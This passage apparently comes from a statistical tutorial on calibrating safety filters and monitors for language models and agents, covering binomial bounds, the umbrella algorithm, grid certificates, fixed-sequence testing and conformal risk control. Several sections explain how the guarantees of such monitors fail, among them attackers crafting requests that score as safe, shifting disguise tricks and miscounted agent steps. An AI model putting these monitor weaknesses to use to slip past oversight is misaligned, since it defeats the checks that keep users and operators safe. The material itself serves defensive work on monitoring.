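So far the filter has had one score per input and one threshold. Carlevaro and colleagues start from something more general, a classifier with an adjustable "scaling parameter" ρ. It computes a number f(x, ρ) for each input x and accepts x if the number is negative. They call the classifier scalable if, for every input, f rises continuously with ρ, is negative when ρ is low enough, and positive when ρ is high enough.

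Under these conditions f crosses zero at exactly one value of ρ, ρ̄(x). The classifier accepts the input at every setting below ρ̄(x) and rejects it at ρ̄(x) and above. An input with a high ρ̄(x) is accepted even at strict settings, so ρ̄(x) can serve as a score for how safe the input looks. Raising ρ can only remove inputs from the accepted region, so the regions for different settings are nested.

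This assumption is easy to satisfy, because adding ρ to the output makes any classifier with a numerical output scalable. If the original classifier accepts x when g(x) < 0, the new one accepts x when g(x) + ρ < 0, and the score is −g(x). How this changes the accepted region depends on the classifier:

- A linear support vector machine separates the classes with a flat boundary. Changing ρ slides the boundary without tilting it.
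- Support vector data description encloses the safe examples in a sphere. Raising ρ shrinks the sphere.
- A neural network may output a probability p that the input is unsafe and accept the input if p is below one half. Here g(x) is p − 1/2, so the score is 1/2 − p.

None of these changes requires retraining. The engineer can also, for example, multiply ρ by a positive quantity that depends on the input. This may change the ranking of inputs, and with it the shape of the regions, but the regions are still nested.

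Retraining can break the nesting. Suppose an engineer makes the classifier stricter by retraining it with a heavier penalty for accepting unsafe inputs. The new classifier may reject more inputs overall but accept a few that the old one rejected. Such an input has no single value of ρ̄(x) at which the classifier starts to reject it. The proof needs one such value for each input, so it no longer applies.

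The engineer might try to do without the ranking by counting the accepted unsafe samples at each setting and choosing a setting with four or fewer. An extreme case shows why this fails. Suppose slightly more than 20% of inputs are unsafe, and the filter has 20 settings whose accepted regions don't overlap, each containing a twentieth of the unsafe inputs. Every setting has a joint probability slightly above 1%, so none is acceptable. Each has a chance of nearly 2.9% of showing four or fewer unsafe samples in the calibration set, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 44%. With nested regions these chances don't accumulate, for the same reason that the nested thresholds in the Clopper–Pearson argument needed no correction. (For a fixed list of separately trained classifiers, Carlevaro and colleagues correct for the number of candidates.)

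A filter that checks the same text many times can still have nested regions. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues study lets a text through only if every safety estimate along the way is at or above the threshold. The lowest estimate is therefore the score of the whole text, and raising the threshold never removes an alarm.

### The umbrella algorithm

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) considers problems in which one kind of mistake matters much more than the other. Its example is cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is worse than telling a healthy patient that they have cancer. The Neyman–Pearson approach, which comes from hypothesis testing, keeps the rate of the serious mistake below a chosen limit and makes the other mistake as rare as possible within that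 limit. The paper's "umbrella algorithm" does this for any classification method that produces a score, such as logistic regression or a random forest.

For a safety filter, the protected class is the unsafe inputs, and the serious mistake is to accept one. The algorithm sets aside half of the unsafe samples and trains the score on the other half together with the safe samples. It then scores the n_U unsafe samples it set aside and uses the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

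Σ C(n_U, j) · (1 − ε)^j · ε^(n_U − j) ≤ δ, summing over j from k to n_U.

The sum is the probability that at least k of the n_U scores fall below the point that a fraction ε of unsafe inputs exceed. Equivalently, it is the probability that at most n_U − k of them land above that point. Counting from the top, the k-th smallest score is the r-th largest with r = n_U − k + 1, and the condition becomes

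B(r − 1; n_U, ε) ≤ δ.

This is the same binomial tail condition with n_U in place of n. Here a trial is an unsafe sample, and a success is an unsafe sample that scores above the point in question. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

Pr(a new input is accepted, given that it is unsafe) ≤ ε.

When the engineer draws from a mixed stream, n_U is random, and the rank depends on it. The guarantee still holds for each value of n_U for which a valid rank exists, because once the labels are known, the unsafe scores are independent draws from the distribution of unsafe scores.

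In this method, safe samples affect the threshold only because they are used to train the score. Tong and colleagues note that more training data of either class will reduce the rate of the less serious mistake, here the false-alarm rate, but will not affect the control of the miss rate.

The method also extends to more than two classes. Tong and colleagues give the example of a dangerous cancer, a less dangerous one and a benign tumour, where a doctor would want to limit errors on the most dangerous class first. *HNPclassifier* (2026) presents a software package for classes ranked by severity. The package uses order statistics to choose the thresholds one after another, which bounds the chance of placing a case in a less serious class than its true one.

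Schirmer and colleagues also calibrate on the unsafe samples in their calibration set when limiting missed detections. They know of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee on the missed-detection rate. Their high-confidence version uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a general-purpose inequality, whereas the umbrella algorithm uses the exact binomial sum.

### Both methods on the same 1,000 samples

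In the running example, the score already exists and all 50 unsafe samples are available for calibration. The table gives the upper Clopper–Pearson limits at 95% confidence for the first six ranks. T_r is the r-th largest unsafe score, and the scores are assumed to have no ties.

| Rank r | Unsafe samples above T_r | Limit on joint probability (1,000 trials) | Limit on miss rate (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
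| 1 | 0 | 0.30% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.47% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.63% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.77% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.91% | 17.4% |
| 6 | 5 | 1.05% | 19.9% |

For a joint risk of 1%, the engineer uses rank 5. At that threshold, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 17% of unsafe inputs. The engineer can fix this rank before seeing any scores, so each of the two limits in that row holds with 95% confidence.

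The two figures are compatible because unsafe inputs are rare in this stream. With no filter, the joint probability would be about 5%, so the filter only has to stop about four fifths of unsafe inputs to bring it down to 1%. An engineer who reads the 1% as a miss rate would greatly overestimate the protection.

For a miss rate of 10%, the umbrella algorithm would choose rank 2. For a miss rate of 5%, no rank is valid, because even the highest unsafe score gives a limit of 5.8%. When there are too few unsafe samples, the umbrella algorithm issues no threshold, while the safety-region theorem allows the filter to accept everything.

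The joint probability is the miss rate times the unsafe share, so the engineer could convert one limit into the other, but this loses precision because the unsafe share is also an estimate. If the engineer gives each estimate half of the 5% chance of error, the upper limits at rank 5 are 19.2% for the miss rate and 6.5% for the unsafe share. Their product is about 1.3%, compared with 0.91% from the direct calculation. To convert in the other direction, the engineer would divide a joint limit of 1.02% by a lower limit of 3.7% on the unsafe share. This gives a miss-rate limit of 27%, compared with 17% from the direct calculation.

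### What 50 unsafe samples can support

An engineer who needs a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence has to find nine more unsafe samples, for a total of 59. If 5% of the stream is unsafe, finding them requires labelling about 180 more inputs.

Another possibility is to lower the confidence to 90%, for which 45 unsafe samples are enough. (Tong and colleagues give this minimum as 29 and assign 45 to a 10% error rate at 95% confidence, but their own formula shows that they have switched the two.)

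Fifty unsafe samples are also enough for a marginal guarantee at the 5% limit. A threshold at the second-highest unsafe score gives an average miss rate of at most 2/51, or 3.9%. At rank 3 the average could be as high as 5.9%, so rank 2 is the largest that meets the limit. The miss rate of the particular threshold in use may still be above 5%.

The number of unsafe samples limits even a marginal guarantee. Luo and colleagues show this for rules that compare the rank of a new score with the ranks of the old unsafe ones, which they argue is the form any distribution-free rule should take. A filter that accepts only inputs scoring above all 50 unsafe samples will still let through up to 1/51 of unsafe inputs on average, or about 2%. To guarantee 1%, the filter would have to flag about half of all inputs at random, including safe ones. In general, they show that guaranteeing a miss rate of ε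 with n_U unsafe samples requires a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n_U + 1) · ε, which is 49% in this case, however good the score is.

If there are no more unsafe samples to collect, the remaining option is to assume something about the distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) discusses a dataset of 181 lung cancer patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. To keep the error rate on that class to at most 5% with 95% confidence, the umbrella algorithm would need 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, nearly twice as many as the dataset contains. The paper proposes a threshold that has no minimum sample size but assumes that the measurements in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The guarantee then depends on how well that assumption fits, and 31 cases aren't many for checking it.

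### Choosing between the guarantees

A joint guarantee suits an operator who wants to limit the total number of unsafe acceptances in a stable stream of inputs. It is informative only if ε is well below the unsafe share, since otherwise a filter that stops nothing satisfies it.

Tong and colleagues apply their algorithm to data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 (0.94%) preceded the start of a state-led mass killing in the following year. A model that never issues a warning would therefore miss every mass killing, yet its joint probability of missed warnings would be below 1% on these data. A useful guarantee here has to concern the miss rate. With a random forest, Tong and colleagues suggest 20% as a reasonable limit on the miss rate at 90% confidence, if political scientists want a false-alarm rate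 of no more than 40%.

The miss rate is also the relevant quantity when the share of unsafe inputs is unknown or likely to change. If unsafe inputs become more common but their scores keep the same distribution, the miss-rate guarantee still holds, while the 1% joint guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the unsafe share in the example rises from 5% to 20%. The limit on the miss rate is still 17.4%, but a joint probability that was 0.9% becomes 3.6%. As long as the miss rate is at most 17.4%, the joint probability stays at or below 1% for any unsafe share up to about 5.7%, which is only slightly above the 5% found in calibration. The filter itself could push the share past that point, since people whose requests it blocks may rephrase them and try again.

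The two guarantees also require different calibration data. To bound the miss rate, the engineer needs only unsafe samples and can collect them separately, for example by paying testers to write harmful requests, provided that these resemble the unsafe inputs the filter will receive. Bounding the joint probability requires a calibration set with safe and unsafe inputs in the same proportions as the stream. Carlevaro and colleagues test their theorem on simulated braking manoeuvres of vehicle platoons, where the proportion of collisions depends on the ranges of speeds and distances they chose to simulate. A joint bound from such data applies to traffic with the same mix of conditions.

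A calibration set with too many unsafe inputs is less harmful than one with too few. If half of the 1,000 samples were unsafe, rank 5 would put the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 unsafe scores. On a stream with 5% unsafe inputs, the average joint probability would be about 0.05%. The 1% guarantee would still hold, but the filter would flag more safe inputs than necessary.

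## Bounding the unsafe share of accepted inputs

The unsafe share matters most to people who see only what a filter accepts. The same rate comes up wherever a score decides when to trust a model. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) limits the proportion of wrong labels among those a model assigns without human review. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) limit the proportion of wrong answers among those a language model gives instead of abstaining. The mathematics in these cases is the same, with "wrong" in place of "unsafe".

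### Why a stricter threshold can be worse

Raising the threshold can't increase the joint probability or the miss rate, because their denominators stay the same. The denominator of the unsafe share is the number of accepted inputs, which falls as the threshold rises.

In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs, 500 of them unsafe, suppose a few attackers have learned to write requests that score as very safe.

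| Threshold | Accepted | Unsafe among them | Joint probability | Miss rate | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.45% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 4,000 | 36 | 0.36% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 15 | 0.15% | 3% | 3% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes 5,000 inputs, of which only nine are unsafe, so the unsafe share of the remaining inputs rises. This happens whenever the removed inputs have a smaller unsafe share than those that remain.

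For some scores, no threshold is good enough. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study a gate that sends an input to a simple model when that model is unlikely to do much worse than an expensive one. They derive a condition that applies to any filter. If a proportion u of the stream is unsafe, the unsafe share of accepted inputs is at most ε exactly when

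(proportion of safe inputs accepted) / (miss rate) ≥ u(1 − ε) / ((1 − u)ε).

For u = 5% and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 5.2. In the table, the ratio is 10.5 at a threshold of 0.50 and 1.7 at 0.95. Raising the threshold far enough always reduces the miss rate, but with a poor score the ratio may never reach the required value.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives conditions under which accuracy among accepted cases rises with the threshold. It suggests dividing the scores into zones and looking for "accuracy inversions", where a zone of higher scores has lower accuracy. This is a sensible check, but with few samples per zone, an inversion can appear or disappear by chance.

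The order-statistic theorem relied on a fixed number of trials and a fixed score c separating thresholds that were too low from acceptable ones. Here, acceptable thresholds can lie on both sides of unacceptable ones, and the trials are the accepted samples, whose number changes with the threshold. A rank chosen in advance therefore can't guarantee a bound on the unsafe share, and the engineer has to look at the labels of the samples above each candidate threshold.

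### The grid certificate

Balaji searches a short list of candidate thresholds and makes each check stricter to account for the search. He calls the resulting threshold and its guarantee a certificate. In this procedure, T_k is the k-th largest score among all calibration samples, both safe and unsafe.

1. Before seeing the calibration data, choose G values of k. Balaji uses at most 20, equally spaced and none below 10.
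2. For each k, count the unsafe samples among the k − 1 that score strictly above T_k.
3. Compute the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for that count in k − 1 trials, at confidence 1 − δ/G instead of 1 − δ.
4. Find the largest k whose limit is at most ε, and accept new inputs that score strictly above T_k. If no k passes, abstain.

Suppose the engineer has 200 samples, 25 of them unsafe, and wants an unsafe share of at most 10% with 90% confidence. The grid is k = 10, 20, …, 200, so G = 20 and each limit must hold with 99.5% confidence. The table shows six of the 20 checks.

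| k | Samples above T_k | Unsafe among them | Observed share | Upper limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 10.2% | no |
| 60 | 59 | 0 | 0% | 8.6% | yes |
| 100 | 99 | 2 | 2.0% | 9.0% | yes |
| 140 | 139 | 6 | 4.3% | 10.9% | no |
| 180 | 179 | 7 | 3.9% | 9.3% | yes |
| 200 | 199 | 24 | 12.1% | 19.2% | no |

If k = 190 also fails, the engineer uses T_180. The failure at k = 140 does not matter, because the procedure allows any candidate that passes.

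### Why the certificate is valid

The proof assumes independent samples from one distribution and continuous scores. Let R(t) be the true unsafe share of inputs that score above t.

For a fixed k from the grid, if T_k = t, then exactly k − 1 samples score above t. The samples were drawn independently, and we have learned only that each of these k − 1 scored above t, so they are independent draws from the population of inputs that score above t. Each is unsafe with probability R(t), so the number of unsafe samples among them is binomial with parameters k − 1 and R(t).

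The Clopper–Pearson limit applies here, so it falls below R(t) with probability at most δ/G. Since this is true for every possible t, it is also true when T_k is random. The procedure can issue a wrong certificate only if the limit is too low for at least one of the G candidates, which has probability at most G · δ/G = δ. If the procedure abstains, the filter accepts nothing and makes no error of this kind.

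Dividing δ by the number of checks is called a Bonferroni correction. It works for any dependence between the checks, and the proof does not require R(t) to fall as t rises.

### Counting the boundary sample

The count of k − 1 samples excludes the one that sets the threshold. Balaji notes that many implementations include it, testing k samples and accepting inputs that score at or above T_k. The guarantee then also requires that, at every score t, an input that scores exactly t is at least as likely to be unsafe as one that scores above t.

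Without this condition, the boundary sample can be more likely to be safe than the rest. In the worst case it is always safe, so it counts as a trial but adds no evidence. The error is small because only one sample is involved. In the example, 51 samples, all safe, would be enough to pass. If the boundary sample is always safe, only the other 50 provide evidence, and at a true unsafe share of 10% all 50 are safe with probability 0.52%, slightly above the permitted 0.5%.

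For continuous scores, the condition holds at every t exactly when the unsafe share never rises as the threshold rises. So counting the boundary sample brings back the monotonicity assumption that the original procedure avoids.

### The smallest set that can pass

The check at k = 50 failed without a single unsafe sample. With no unsafe samples in m trials, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the p for which (1 − p)^m = δ/G. This p is at most ε exactly when

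m ≥ log(G/δ) / −log(1 − ε).

Balaji calls this number, rounded up, the certification floor. For ε = δ = 10% and G = 20, it is log(200)/0.105, which rounds up to 51. Lowering ε to 5% raises the floor to 104. At ε = 10%, the minimum rises to 72 if one of the samples above the threshold is unsafe, and to 90 if two are.

These are counts of accepted samples, so the calibration set usually has to be larger. In the previous section's example, with 1,000 samples and 50 unsafe ones, an engineer who wanted to bound the unsafe share at 1% with 95% confidence would need the 597 highest-scoring samples to contain no unsafe input. A better score makes that more likely but doesn't change the minimum number of accepted samples.

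A sharper confidence limit would not help much because, as Balaji points out, the test behind the Clopper–Pearson limit is already the most powerful non-randomized test for a fixed number of trials. Reducing the correction for the search would help more. With a single candidate fixed in advance, the floor would be 22 instead of 51. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tries every calibration score as a threshold and divides δ by n, which raises the floor to 73 with 200 samples.

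### Fixed-sequence testing

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the risk there is above ε, and tests it on the calibration data. This turns the search for a threshold into a multiple-testing problem, for which statisticians have less conservative corrections than Bonferroni's. In fixed-sequence testing, the engineer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, then tests each in turn at the full δ. The engineer stops at the first threshold whose hypothesis is not rejected and may use any threshold before it.

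*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) includes a short proof that the probability of certifying a threshold whose true risk exceeds ε is at most δ. To certify any such threshold, the engineer must first certify the earliest one in the list. That threshold is fixed, so it passes with probability at most δ. If the list contains no such threshold, this error cannot occur.

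The proof holds for any order, but a bad order can end the search early. The natural order runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest, which works well if the unsafe share mostly rises along the way. When the best starting point is unclear, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starts and divide δ among them.

A search that starts at the strictest threshold can stop immediately, because very few samples lie above it. Nine error-free samples give a limit of 22.6% at δ = 10%, so the search fails at its first step for any target below that. In an image-classification test with ε = 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images.

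Balaji's version, FS-floor, makes this starting point part of the procedure:

1. Choose the thresholds from the training data, so that they would accept the top 2%, 4%, 6% and so on of training scores.
2. Start at the first threshold expected to accept at least c times the floor of calibration samples. The floor is now 22, because each test uses the full δ.
3. Loosen the threshold step by step until a test fails, and keep the last one that passed.

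With c = 1, a single unsafe sample would usually end the search immediately, so Balaji picks c between 1 and 4 by simulation before calibration. With 200 samples and c = 2, the search would start at the threshold expected to accept 44 samples, where one unsafe sample is tolerable.

Using the full δ also makes later tests easier to pass. In the example above, the set of 139 samples contained six unsafe ones. If the true unsafe share were 10%, the probability of seeing six or fewer would be 1.2%, so the set fails at the grid's 0.5% level but would pass at the full 10%. On grade-school maths problems, FS-floor accepted more solutions on average than the grid certificate for every combination of model and score that Balaji tried. FS-floor also doesn't need to assume that the scores are continuous, because its thresholds are fixed before calibration.

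### Searching from the loose end

Some published procedures search the thresholds in the wrong direction. Fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure. Uddin and colleagues cite it to justify running every test at the full δ without correction, but their algorithm starts with the loosest threshold, continues past failures, and returns the first threshold that passes. This gives every bad threshold a chance to pass by luck.

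For example, suppose the score is unrelated to safety and slightly more than 10% of inputs are unsafe, so every threshold misses a 10% target. With 100 calibration samples and δ = 10%, some threshold still passes in about 23% of calibration sets, and the algorithm then issues a wrong certificate. This percentage grows with the size of the calibration set, because there are more chances to pass.

The unsafe share in this case is the same at every threshold, so it never rises with the threshold. Monotonicity alone therefore doesn't justify searching at the full δ. In the proof for T_r, lowering the threshold left the number of trials unchanged and could only add exceedances. Here it also adds trials, so a run of safe samples can bring the lower threshold's limit below ε after higher thresholds have failed.

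Wang and colleagues argue that they can avoid a Bonferroni correction because the error rate among accepted answers is "typically" monotone in the threshold. Their formal rule requires the limit to be at most ε at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. Taken literally, no threshold would pass this rule at ordinary risk levels, because a threshold that accepts only one answer has a limit of 95% at their δ of 5%, even if that answer is correct. Elsewhere they describe taking the loosest threshold that passes, which has the same flaw as the search by Uddin and colleagues. Their test results stay below the target on average over 100 data splits, but that average doesn't establish how often an individual threshold exceeds the target.

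### Why conformal risk control does not apply directly

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. The method chooses the least strict setting at which the average calibration loss, plus a small allowance for the new input, is at most ε. Its guarantee is marginal, and the proof requires that no sample's loss rises as the setting becomes stricter.

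To use the method here, the engineer first has to express the unsafe share as an average loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 1 to an unsafe input that the filter accepts, 0 to a safe input that it accepts, and ε to any input that it rejects. The average loss is at most ε exactly when the unsafe share of accepted inputs is at most ε. However, this loss is not monotone, because it rises from 0 to ε on a safe input when the threshold rises past that input's score.

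Without monotonicity the method can fail badly. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an example in which m settings each have an average loss of p, above the target, and one final setting has no loss. The losses at different settings are independent. If q is the chance that a bad setting looks acceptable on the calibration data, the expected loss is

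p · (1 − (1 − q)^m).

If p is 20%, the target is 10% and there are 100 calibration samples, q is about 0.23%. The expected loss is then about 0.5% with ten bad settings and about 18% with 1,000.

One general repair is to replace each sample's loss with the highest loss it would have at the current setting or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone, which restores the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. It is useless for the unsafe share, because every safe sample would have a loss of ε at every threshold, since a strict enough threshold would reject it and give it that loss. The average would then be at least ε, leaving no room for the allowance, and the filter would reject everything.

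*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) applies the same idea to the average instead of to each sample. A threshold qualifies only if the observed average is acceptable there and at every stricter threshold, which rules out isolated thresholds that pass only because of random fluctuations.

Other repairs add a safety margin. Aldirawi and colleagues show that with m candidate settings and n samples, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most order √(log m / n). For 100 settings, this bound is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 samples and 1.8 points with 10,000. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 10% with 1,000 samples, the engineer would have to set the target at 4.4%.

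Angelopoulos derives a margin from stability, meaning how much the result changes when one sample is added or removed. He tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. By resampling the calibration data, he estimated a margin of only 0.6 percentage points, but he does not prove that this estimate is reliable and leaves that to future work. *Learn then Test* was considerably more cautious on the same task, as expected of a high-confidence method.

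### When certificates are rare

The grid certificate and FS-floor are both valid in the sense that at most a fraction δ of all calibration sets lead to a wrong certificate. Calibration sets for which the procedure abstains count as successes. But an operator who deploys a filter wants to know how likely the certificate is to be wrong given that the procedure issued one.

Let P be the probability that the procedure issues a certificate. A certificate can be wrong only if the procedure issues one, so

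Pr(wrong, given that a certificate was issued) = Pr(wrong) / P ≤ δ/P.

If δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate for half of calibration sets, up to 20% of issued certificates can be wrong. If it issues one for only 10% of calibration sets, every issued certificate can be wrong.

Balaji shows that a valid procedure can reach that bound. Suppose more than a fraction ε of the stream is unsafe, and a procedure ignores the calibration data. With probability δ it accepts every input, and otherwise it abstains. It issues a wrong certificate with probability δ, which the guarantee permits, but every certificate it issues is wrong. This procedure is artificial, but in some of Balaji's simulations of the grid certificate, more than half of the issued certificates were wrong.

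The T_r rule for a fixed set of n samples does not have this problem, because whether it abstains depends only on n, ε and δ, so the engineer can tell before seeing any scores. The same is true of the umbrella algorithm once the number of unsafe samples is known. For the unsafe share, however, whether a certificate is issued depends on how many unsafe samples happened to score highly, and the same chance variation that leads to a certificate can also make it wrong.

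Repeated attempts make this worse for the operator. If a team collects a fresh calibration set after every abstention until it gets a certificate, its chance of ending up with a wrong one is exactly Pr(wrong)/P. Trying many scores and deploying those that pass has a similar effect. Suppose good scores get a certificate 80% of the time, always a correct one, and useless scores get one 10% of the time, always a wrong one. If half the scores a company tries are good, about 11% of its certificates are wrong. If only one in 20 is good, about 70% are wrong, even though the procedure is valid for each score.

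An operator cannot learn P from the certificate. Balaji recommends reporting P with every certificate and treating the guarantee as uninformative about issued certificates when P is no greater than δ. An operator can roughly forecast P before calibration by simulating the procedure with the planned number of samples, the unsafe share in the training data and the score's AUROC. Choosing a smaller δ lowers the numerator of δ/P, but it also raises the certification floor, which makes certificates rarer. More calibration samples help if the score can meet the target at some threshold; otherwise, every certificate will be wrong however many samples the operator collects.

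## What the proof needs: independence, a fixed score and correct labels

The proof for T_r assumes that the calibration samples are independent draws from one distribution and that the score does not depend on them. Ranking only the unsafe samples, or only the safe ones, also requires correct labels. Real calibration sets often break these conditions. Some violations only make the filter too strict, but others remove the guarantee without any sign in the calibration data. We assume throughout that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration set.

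### What exchangeability guarantees

The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability. The symmetry argument for independent data still applies, so a new score exceeds T_r with probability r/(n + 1), or less if there are ties.

With n = 100 and r = 5, the exceedance probability averaged over calibration sets is 5/101, or 4.95%, so rank 5 meets a marginal target of 5%. But even if the data are independent, the threshold's exceedance probability is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that it is at most 5% has to use rank 2.

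The gap between the two guarantees narrows as the calibration set grows. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates that for a marginal target of 5%, it takes 1,806 samples to have a 95% chance that the exceedance probability is between 4% and 6%, and 7,278 to have the same chance that it is between 4.5% and 5.5%.

A high-confidence guarantee implies a weaker marginal one. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point this out in *E-valuator*, which presents a method for stopping AI agents' runs that are going to fail. If the error is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the average error is at most ε + δ, because the limit fails for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets and those sets add at most δ to the average. This bound is very loose for T_r. With n = 100, r = 2 and ε = δ = 5%, it gives 10%, while the true average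 is 2.0%.

*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that statisticians often call the high-confidence version "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This guarantee still averages over new inputs, so *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) separates guarantees that hold for a given calibration set from those that hold for a given input. If a tenth of unsafe inputs are in one language, for example, a filter that misses 4% of all unsafe inputs may miss 40% of those in that language and none of the rest.

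### An urn with 373 scores

Exchangeability is not enough for the high-confidence guarantee. For example, suppose an urn holds 373 different scores. We draw 372 of them without replacement as the calibration set, and the last one is the new input's score. The 373 scores are exchangeable because every order of drawing is equally likely. But they are not independent, because anyone who knows what the urn held can work out the last score from the first 372.

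For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the largest valid rank with 372 independent samples is 28. At this rank, the exceedance probability would be above 10% for 4.2% of calibration sets, within the permitted 5%.

In the urn, the new score lies above T_28 exactly when it is one of the 28 largest of the 373. The calibration set determines the new score, so the conditional risk of exceeding T_28 is 1 in those cases and 0 in all others. The bound therefore fails for 28/373, or 7.5%, of calibration sets, which is more than δ allows.

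The average risk is 7.5% in both cases, as the marginal guarantee requires. With independent data, the risk of an individual threshold varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. In the urn, each threshold has a risk of either 0 or 100%. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which studies rules for intervening in agents' runs, also warns that exchangeability alone does not generally ensure coverage for a given calibration set, and Gao states the same limit for alarm thresholds.

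Markov's inequality still gives a weaker bound without requiring independence. If the average risk is at most r/(n + 1), the risk can exceed ε on at most a fraction r/((n + 1)ε) of calibration sets. For ε = δ = 5%, the engineer would need 399 samples instead of 59. In the urn example, with 372 scores, only rank 1 would be valid instead of rank 28.

The urn resembles a common experiment in which researchers randomly split a benchmark into calibration and test parts. This makes the scores exchangeable, however the benchmark was built. Marques F. proves that the number of exceedances among m new inputs then follows the beta-binomial distribution, as it does for independent data. The urn is the case m = 1. A random split therefore supports an exact prediction about the test part, but not about inputs from outside the benchmark.

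### A shared hidden condition

Samples may also be dependent because they share an unrecorded circumstance. Suppose a trick for disguising harmful requests circulates in some months but not others, and an engineer collects all the calibration data in one month. The requests are independent within that month but not across all possible months, because one disguised request makes it more likely that the trick is circulating and that other requests will use it.

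The high-confidence guarantee still holds if the filter is used under the same condition it was calibrated in. In a month with or without the trick, the samples are independent draws from that month's distribution, so the bound fails with probability at most δ. The overall probability of failure is a weighted average of the probabilities for the two kinds of month, so it is also at most δ, and the engineer doesn't need to know which kind of month it is.

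The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden condition and then drawn independent samples under it. Marques F. uses this theorem to show that in any such sequence without ties, the long-run fraction of new inputs above T_r follows the Beta law exactly. The urn doesn't contradict this result, because it is empty after 373 draws and so has no long run.

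The guarantee applies to the risk under the condition that held during calibration. If the trick appears afterward, the distribution changes and the argument no longer applies. Collecting more requests from the same month does not help, since even 10,000 of them are still one draw from the population of months. To get a guarantee for a randomly chosen future month, an engineer needs data from many months and has to treat each month as one sample.

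Other kinds of dependence, such as the influence of one measurement on the next in a time series, weaken the guarantee but don't necessarily invalidate it. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) allows for such dependence by adding a slack term η to the permitted error, so a marginal limit of 5% becomes 5% + η.

### What counts as one sample

The same question comes up whenever a monitor checks one task repeatedly. A language-model agent may take 30 steps to book a trip, and the monitor scores each step. Successive scores are closely related because they come from the same task and largely the same text. Counting them as 30 calibration samples causes two errors.

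One is that the guarantee then covers the false-alarm rate per step, when the engineer needs the rate per run. In the first section's example, a rate of 5% per step became 40% over ten independent steps. Gao adds that without independence the rate per run can be anything from 5%, if the alarms always coincide, to 50%, if no two ever occur in the same run. No amount of data on individual steps can therefore determine the rate per run.

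The other error is to overstate n. Suppose six runs have ten steps each and the scores within a run are almost identical. The engineer counts 60 samples and uses the largest score as the threshold for ε = 5%. With 60 independent samples, this threshold would be too low with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The data effectively contain only six independent samples, so the probability is about 0.95^6, or 74%.

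Sadhuka and colleagues solve both problems by calibrating on each run's maximum score. In their method, a high score means that the run looks likely to fail, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold. A successful run therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The engineer records the highest score in each of n successful runs that were not used to build the score, then applies the usual rank rule to these n maxima.

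The runs have to be independent, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. Runs can also differ in length, because each run's length is drawn along with its steps. But if the agent is later allowed many more steps, its maximum scores per run will tend to be higher than those in the calibration set.

An engineer who wants a rate per step can pick one step at random from each run. The n steps are then independent, and the guarantee applies to a random step from a random run, with n still equal to the number of runs.

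Sometimes even a run is too small a unit. Gao studies agents that make ten attempts at the same task and groups all ten into one sample. The sample's score for the false-alarm calculation is the highest score among its safe attempts. The highest score among any unsafe attempts counts separately towards the detection rate. The threshold then limits the chance of any false alarm in ten attempts, so it doesn't suit a system that makes one attempt or 20. Grouping can also leave too few samples. In one of Gao's four case studies, the calibration set contained only 23 independent safe units, and setting any threshold at ε = 10% requires 29.

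### A score fixed before calibration

The proof compares T_r with a fixed score c, where a fraction ε of the population scores above c. If the engineer changes the scoring rule in response to the calibration data, c changes too, and the number of calibration scores above c is no longer binomial.

The bound can fail completely if the model memorises the calibration samples during training. Suppose a high score means "looks safe", and the engineer trains the model on the same unsafe samples that will set the threshold. The model then gives each of these samples a score of 0, but gives new unsafe inputs scores of about 0.3. The threshold is 0 whichever calibration score sets it, so the filter accepts every new unsafe input, although the binomial calculation may give a miss rate below 5%.

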